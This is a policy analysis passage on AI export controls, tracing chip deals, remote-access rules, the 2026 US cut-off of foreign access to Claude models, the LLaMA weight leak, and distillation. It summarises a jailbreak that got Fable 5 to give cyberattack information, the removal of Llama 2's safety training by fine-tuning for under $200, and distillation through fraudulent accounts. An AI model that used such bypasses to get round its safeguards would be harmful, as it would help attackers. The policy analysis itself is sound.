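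Supporters of the leverage strategy want to supply chips on the condition that partners accept security standards or loosen their ties with China. G42 offers some evidence that this works. Before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and was removing Chinese hardware from its data centres. But it could in principle buy Chinese equipment again, and the United States cannot easily take back chips already delivered.

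Yearly deliveries give a supplier more leverage than one large shipment. Canada had little leverage over India once the CIRUS reactor was running on Indian fuel, but the United States kept its leverage over Taiwan, which still needed American fuel for its power stations. An operator in Abu Dhabi that wants to stay near the frontier will need each new generation of chips, so Washington can threaten to withhold the next one. An operator content with the chips it already has would be much harder to influence.

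Chip sales don't obviously remove a partner's reason to build its own frontier model. Unlike reactor fuel, which lets a country do without an enrichment plant, AI chips are the main equipment for training such a model. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, founded an AI university in 2019 and wants to be a world leader in the field. It may forgo Chinese chips if it can buy American ones, but the American chips also make that ambition easier to achieve.

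### Frontier chips at home and lesser ones abroad

Egan proposes a compromise in which the United States and its closest allies keep the computing power needed to train frontier models and provide "subfrontier" computing to partners around the world. She thinks pure restriction is failing because smugglers get chips into China, American companies struggle to find enough electricity at home, and governments with money and energy are building large data centres anyway. She would rather those governments build on American technology than on someone else's.

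She also wants the United States to offer partners useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. This follows the logic of the nuclear fuel bank more closely than the chip deals do, because the partner would receive the finished service instead of the equipment.

The difficulty is that a fixed amount of computing power becomes more capable over time. Egan cites research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equivalent model about every eight months. Suppose that today's frontier model takes an amount F to train and the partner can afford only a smaller amount S. The partner could then match today's frontier model after about

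t = 8 × log₂(F / S) months.

This takes 24 months with one-eighth of the compute and about four and a half years with one-hundredth. The estimate assumes that the partner learns of the new algorithms and buys no more chips in the meantime; more chips would shorten the wait.

Whether such a delay is enough depends on the danger. In a military rivalry, the United States may care most about staying ahead, and American models would have improved by the time the partner caught up with today's model. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous two years later, even if better models existed by then.

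The compromise also fits the Abu Dhabi campus poorly, because five gigawatts is a lot of computing power for a site meant to stay below the frontier. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Egan recommends safeguards to ensure that they do not overtake the United States. This condition is much looser, since a site could be large enough to train frontier models and still meet it, as long as the United States had more computing power. She would include Britain and Australia among the trusted partners for frontier work.

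### Renting the chips from somewhere else

A host country can keep every chip inside its borders and still pass the computing power to a third country. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia this way, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarises. The contract was worth around $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The chips were Blackwells, each with about two and a half times the rated performance of an H100, so the cluster was seven or eight times the size that now requires a licence. Telepolis also reports allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

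The Remote Access Security Act would bring such rentals under export law by authorising the Commerce Department to license remote use of controlled equipment and to punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when the department issued its own rule in November. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had lobbied for the act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that lobbying against the government.

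The November rule still affects Gulf operators, since it applies to whoever possesses the chips and does not exempt American-owned data centres abroad. Starting to serve a large Chinese customer requires authorisation, even with chips the operator installed earlier, as National Law Review explains. The rule also covers a middleman that rents the capacity to train models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If an operator will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation.

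Enforcement depends heavily on those customer records. A Chinese company could use a front company, or rent a few hundred chips at each of several sites. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads, so splitting one large training run between sites would not help, but capacity used for unrelated experiments might not be added together. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

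Congress may soon give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, and that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who also sponsored the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. Nvidia has said it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt tracking software. Such software can show that a chip has left Abu Dhabi, but location data alone can't identify who is renting the chip.

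A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Caps on chips for most countries; control on closed weights | The government repealed it and never enforced it |
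| Commerce's remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold | In force since 19 November; legal authority in doubt |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to license remote use | Passed the House; not law by mid-November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban on Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; limits on remote use | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law |
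| Chip Security Act | Tracking of exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law |

The cases of remote use described above come from South-East Asia, and none involves the Abu Dhabi campus or the new Saudi sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security also left the Gulf states off its list of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This is only weak evidence that the Gulf sites are secure, because the large clusters there are new and the INF Tech case became public through journalists rather than the data centre. Theft of a model's weights would be even less likely to become known.

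### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Alongside these controls, the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to organise US partners around securing the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chip factories to data centres. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported that the UAE attended the first summit but did not sign the founding declaration there. The UAE joined early in 2026. By the second summit in June, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean lists the usual criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

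On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Saudi Arabia did not sign. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets out a shared understanding of two things the signatories want to protect.

"Sensitive technologies" are those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The definition covers software and knowledge as well as goods, so it is broad enough to include model weights and training methods, although the text mentions neither. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and communications networks on which AI supply chains depend.

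The signatories call the protection of both "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement. They also resolve to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would deal with the security and resilience of AI. But the declaration contains no inspections, penalties or common licensing rules. It does not commit Qatar or the UAE to refuse Chinese customers, admit American auditors or leave foreign-owned chips alone. Any such binding duties have to come from export licences, contracts or national law. The Treaty of Almelo, by contrast, gave each Urenco partner a veto over exports.

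The next day, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines, according to VOA. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of American policy, since the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access on the day of the signing. But the group is not based on shared ideology, as it includes Gulf monarchies that do business with China.

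Membership also does not guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration in San Francisco, but the rule announced that day made it one of the five countries that now need a special licence because of the risk of diversion.

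## Allies cut off: Britain in 1946 and users of Claude in 2026

Britain helped start the American atomic bomb project, lost its access a year after the war, and tested its own bomb in 1952. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of Anthropic's Claude models, and European politicians responded by calling for models of their own. Both cases could support the claim that sharing removes a partner's motive to build, but only if the partner built because it was denied access. It may already have had other reasons.

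### Britain's part in the wartime project

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. A British government committee agreed in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Washington to start a full-scale programme. Roosevelt then suggested a joint effort, but the British thought they were ahead and were slow to reply. By early 1943 the American project was much larger than the British one, and its managers had almost stopped sharing information with Britain.

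Churchill and Roosevelt restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against a third party, or tell a third party about it, without the other's consent. About two dozen scientists from the British side went to Los Alamos, where they learned in detail how the plutonium bomb worked, but the Americans kept them away from the reactors at Hanford that produced the plutonium. Britain therefore ended the war knowing much more about how to design a bomb than about how to make the material for it.

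In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war until both governments decided to end it. They kept the agreement from Congress, and after Roosevelt's death American officials could not find their copy.

### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely unaware of these promises. The Act, usually named after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, created a civilian commission to run atomic energy and banned the release of "restricted data" on weapons and nuclear material. It made no exception for allies. While Congress was debating the bill, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist hardened opinion against sharing. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. Churchill later told Parliament that McMahon had said there would have been no such Act if the senator had seen the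 Quebec Agreement.

In January 1947 Clement Attlee, the prime minister, and five other ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design team. The design closely followed the American plutonium bomb of 1945. Britain exploded its bomb on 3 October 1952 in the hull of a frigate off north-western Australia.

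Wartime sharing made this much easier because Britain still had its trained scientists after it lost access, just as India later kept its reactor and engineers when Canada withdrew.

### Would Britain have built one anyway?

Britain began preparing before Congress acted. In August 1945 Attlee wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. In December 1945 ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, eight months before Truman signed the Act. They still had reason to expect American help then, since Truman had promised "full and effective cooperation" in November and did not refuse to help Britain build a plant until the following April. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought the decision to make a bomb owed less to any immediate threat than to an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have such a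 weapon.

The best evidence for this reading comes from 1949, when American officials offered to set aside American-made bombs for Britain if it cut back its own programme. Britain would have had bombs sooner that way. The British chiefs of staff refused, arguing that a first-class power should not depend on another country for so important a weapon. They were willing to limit the British programme in exchange for some American bombs, but not to give it up.

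The talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on British vetting of him, much as Urenco's British and German partners later relied on Dutch vetting of Khan. So the most damaging leak from the wartime partnership helped the Soviet Union, not Britain, which Congress had cut off in 1946.

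Still, the denial probably had some effect. Building a reactor leaves a government free to decide about weapons later, and ministers decided to build the bomb only after the Act. They also doubted that America would defend Europe, as NATO did not yet exist. With steady American cooperation, Britain might have settled for a smaller programme, as its chiefs of staff were willing to do in 1949, but it very probably would still have had one.

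Canada had also been a wartime partner, had its own reactor project, and lost access under the same Act, but it never built a bomb. Its government had told parliament in December 1945 that it did not intend to build one. The Act seems to have made little difference to whether Britain or Canada wanted a weapon.

### The agreement of 1958

Congress relaxed the rules in 1958. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made American leaders keener to work with allies on science. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and Britain soon adopted an American warhead design and dropped some of its own.

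The condition makes sense as a way to avoid creating new nuclear powers, since it limits help to states that already have the bomb. But it also rewarded Britain for having built one, because an ally that had accepted the restrictions of 1946 and built no bomb got no designs in 1958.

Renewed sharing did replace some British work, though. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own expensive long-range missile, Blue Streak, as a weapon after Washington agreed to supply an American one called Skybolt. When the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain did not restart its own project, because within weeks it was able to negotiate for an equivalent American missile, Polaris. Britain accepted dependence on America for the missile, but not for the bomb it carried.

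### Who had Mythos before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to vetted organisations. It did this through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them time to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The organisations had hosted access and never received the weights.

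Mythos had about 40 early partners, and the only one outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access too. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks used every day, but no European institution could see the findings, The Next Web reported.

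The White House was already trying to influence who could join. It opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, as reported in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

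In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, and an ENISA source said nobody had confirmed the access yet, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Info.sk adds that they had to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) discusses only Mythos Preview, and says each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and it went to partners who already had the preview, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Some later accounts wrongly say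 that Europe received Mythos 5 on 2 June. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that ENISA and NATO got the model that day and lost it ten days later.

It is less clear whether any EU body could use Mythos in June. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission had recently gained access. But in September a Commission spokesman announced ENISA's access as new, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA, at least, seems to have lost only an offer of access in June.

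| Model | Release in 2026 | Access outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April | AISI from the start; organisations in over 15 countries from June, once they met security terms |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | General public until 12 June, and again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Partners with the preview, if at all, until 12 June; ENISA by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Nobody at release |

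### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Partners who already had Mythos Preview could therefore presumably keep using it.

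The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the administration. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the report gave no evidence, and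 Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. This suggests that the jailbreak added little danger. Anthropic wanted its own model back on sale, but it named the models it tested, so others with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

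The government could still reasonably have feared a better jailbreak. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. But a ban based on nationality is a poor response to that risk, because the order as written would have cut off a British hospital while letting an American criminal keep using Fable 5.

Some people suspected other motives for the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to accept "all lawful purposes" as the limit on military use of its models, and the two were in court. The administration denied any connection, though the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the order to that dispute, The Irish Times reported. Either explanation was bad news for allies. Canada cut India off because of something India had done, whereas British and French users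 of Claude had done nothing to cause their loss of access and could not have avoided it by behaving better.

### No exception for the G7

The leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met at Evian in France the following week. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked the Americans to exempt British users. An American official called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Another source said Britain had "zero chance" of an exemption, and officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide than to particular allies, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

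A worldwide rule makes some sense, because if the safeguards are weak, an attacker can work through an account in London as easily as one in Lagos. But a model such as Mythos 5 goes only to named organisations, so the supplier can judge each one separately.

According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, the G7 governments discussed that idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as a "trusted partners" scheme whose partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron pursued it with Amodei and other technology executives. RUSI reports that the summit settled nothing.

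### Access returns, on Washington's terms

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, DW reported. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not return for foreign partners. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

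In July CNBC's sources said that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use the restricted models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both claims can be true, since a company that has just had its main product switched off at 90 minutes' notice may well agree to take part.

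AISI was the first foreign body to test Mythos, but its director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out on 1 September. Later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

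A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy either allowed exceptions or let AISI test models after the American tests.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was very confident AISI could test the latest generation of models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about its permanence, he said. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying for the change and says the American policy also kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI.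 Other reports say Anthropic never explained why AISI didn't get the model.

By late November, Anthropic was offering a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, which could apply through its verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What defenders lost

The roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months, by Anthropic's count. An excluded organisation could still benefit if a partner repaired software they both used, but it could not use the same tool to find flaws in its own systems.

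For most foreign users of Fable 5, losing access for nearly three weeks mainly interrupted ordinary work. ENISA's delay mattered more for security. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By 10 September, when the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, 100 days of that period had passed, which was between a quarter and just over half of the head start that Glasswing was supposed to give defenders. When ENISA received Mythos 5, American organisations already had Mythos 5.1.

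The order explains only part of the delay. ENISA and Anthropic were negotiating the scope of access before 12 June and continued for weeks after the order ended. ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence, and the EU is building a secure testing platform for such models, due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

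The EU also had a partial substitute in OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it could already use on 1 July. But OpenAI is also American, and that summer it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners after the government raised concerns. A second supplier protects a customer from one company's decisions, but not from a government that controls both suppliers. The IAEA's experts had the same worry about back-up supplies of reactor fuel.

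Macron argued at the time that keeping such tools from allies was dangerous because allies need them to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. An attack on a European bank or supplier could also spread to American companies, so allies' weaker defences put the United States at risk too.

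The opposing argument is that every additional user adds a chance of misuse or a stolen password, and that American agencies should find a model's worst problems first. This is a fair reason to delay a release by a few weeks, but a weaker reason to exclude AISI, whose job is to look for those problems.

### Did the cut-off make allies build?

Politicians said it should. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can switch off. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat blamed a preference for regulating AI over building it, Nolan reports. The EU said the order showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate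 G7*.

Most of the actual plans predate the order. The Commission said in April 2025 that it would propose a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing infrastructure. RUSI wrote in June that the Commission had just announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes the proposed act and support for European AI tools. Calls for a European equivalent of Mythos also came before the order, and Info.sk had reported them by 1 June as a reaction to Europe's absence from the first list of partners.

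British companies, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, announced in the same period that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order may have made the announcement more attractive, but a group of large defence contractors is unlikely to have agreed on the project within days of the order. Even after access returned, Narayan planned to argue in October that Britain should develop more technology itself.

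The projects that RUSI lists as possible beneficiaries of the cut-off also predate it. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, and Singapore's national programme was already building on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI's view that restrictions will push more countries in this direction is plausible, but showing a change would require an example of a government or large company that switched after June, and RUSI does not give one.

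This case resembles Britain's in 1946 in that the partner had started to move towards independence before the formal denial, which then gave supporters of independence a better argument. Exclusion in a broader sense may have started earlier, since Truman was already refusing help in the spring of 1946 and Europeans had no access to Mythos in April 2026. If so, we would understate the effect of denial by looking only at the dates of the Act and the order. But even the earlier exclusion can't explain Attlee's view in August 1945, or a European computing plan that was a year older than Mythos.

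The two cases differ more in what the partner could do next. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and with a determined government behind them they could copy it in a few years. A Glasswing partner kept the list of flaws it had found and some skill in using the model, but it can't learn from either how to train one, though distillation might still give it some of the model's abilities. A copied model would also become outdated much faster. A plutonium bomb of 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1952, whereas an AI model that took six years to match Mythos would be far behind by the time it was ready.

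A lack of money and chips is an even bigger obstacle. Semafor reported that Mistral, France's leading AI developer, was seeking funds in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly one-fortieth of Anthropic's. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI compute, and they expect a large gap to remain until 2030. They conclude that a country like Sweden cannot sustain frontier development alone and should join a multinational project. Governments that cannot afford to build their own model may respond to being denied access by using someone else's, an option Britain did not have in 1947.

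A cut-off can therefore harm the supplier even if no new frontier developer appears. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that Washington cannot persuade allies to adopt American AI while refusing them its best models. If those allies turn to Chinese open-weight models, the United States loses customers and the ability to see or stop what they do.

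So far most partners have tried both to keep their access to American AI and to reduce their need for it. In late June, while Mythos 5 was still closed to them, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that would gain from a shift away from American models, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could. "We'll build around what we can't," he said.

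## Copies of model weights: the LLaMA leak and later safeguards

The United States could end foreign use of two Claude models within hours because users had only hosted access. By contrast, Meta let outside researchers download the weights of its LLaMA language model in February 2023. About a week later, the weights leaked and anyone could download them.

### How LLaMA got out

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It matched or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy, and Meta said it would judge each application separately. The licence allowed only non-commercial use. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying this was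 to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February. On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the files. People downloading a torrent share pieces of it with each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta defended its release policy and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. At least one copy on GitHub went offline, but this did not affect the torrents.

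Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, call the leak predictable and ask developers to be realistic about what a restricted release will achieve. Simple arithmetic supports them. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among 300 recipients is about 95 per cent. A deal with one government formally involves far fewer recipients, but that government may give hundreds of employees and contractors access to the file.

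The leak also left honest researchers worse off than dishonest ones. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". *Runaway LLaMA* similarly complains that conscientious researchers would obey the licence while others ignored it.

### What people did with it

By 4 March, one user had the smallest version of LLaMA running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). A high-end gaming card of the time had 24 gigabytes. Others used LLaMA to imitate Star Trek characters or to write profiles and messages on the dating app Tinder.

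Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600 by training the smallest LLaMA model further on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. They held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. They also soon took down the public demo because it gave false and troubling answers. Other developers published similar models within weeks.

In a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. Meta had trained few refusals into LLaMA, so users had few safeguards to remove. The senators expected spammers and criminals to adopt the model, but the actual uses they listed were the Tinder messages and Alpaca. In a more serious case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an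 early Llama model for military intelligence work. It is unclear whether their copy came from the leak, and Meta dismissed the model as outdated.

In July 2023, Meta stopped relying on selective access and published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

The lack of a known disaster after the LLaMA leak is weak evidence about what would happen if a frontier model leaked today. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company may now rent without a licence could do that much computation in about three weeks. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Nobody was using LLaMA to find thousands of serious software flaws, as Anthropic's partners have done with Mythos.

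The case also misleads by overstating how many people could run a leaked frontier model. A hobbyist could run a 7-billion-weight model at home, but not one with a trillion weights. The leak is better evidence on whether a developer can get its weights back. Meta could not, even with a licence, a list of recipients and a large legal department.

### What a copy is good for

A copy of the weights appeals to a government with secret files mainly because nobody else sees the requests, but that is also the main danger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once weights are published, the developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. The same is true of a plain copy in a ministry.

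The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a language or a profession. It can also remove safeguards, because a model refuses dangerous requests only as a result of earlier training. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. So a well-meaning partner might make the model less safe.

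The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI's agreement on these risks is more convincing because it has a commercial interest in openness. According to the framework, the largest models also take so much computing power and skill to run and adapt that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

That is right, but the amount of computing power is smaller than it sounds. A trillion weights at one byte each fill the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold the model. If the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, the 300 billion tokens a month that OpenAI has offered NATO's communications agency would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or a month's work for around 60 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. Generating text is usually less efficient than that, so the real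 number might be several hundred. A state hacking unit could find that many chips, but a country would need far more to give the model to all its businesses.

A partner with a copy also lacks the developer's engineers and the software that connects the model to other tools. It gets later versions only if the supplier agrees to send them. If the developer corrects a flaw, the partner's copy keeps the flaw unless the partner installs the correction. As with chips, the supplier therefore keeps influence only over a partner that wants to stay up to date.

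The supplier cannot recall the copy, because the partner could return one drive and keep the weights on another. The supplier can ask the partner to promise to delete the weights, but it would have to search every computer the partner owns to verify the deletion.

The senators asked Meta whether it had considered hosted access or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta provided. Either would have kept the LLaMA files off 4chan, although hosted access can also leak.

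### Distillation: copying a model from its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would. The student never receives the teacher's weights and picks up only abilities that show in the answers, often imperfectly.

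Distillation is common and usually legitimate. Developers use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, greatly improved their reasoning. The 2026 dispute is about allegations that Chinese companies used fake accounts to distil American models without permission.

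In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first detailed accusation, which said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well, in a letter to lawmakers that Lawfare describes. In September, it published much higher counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
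| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

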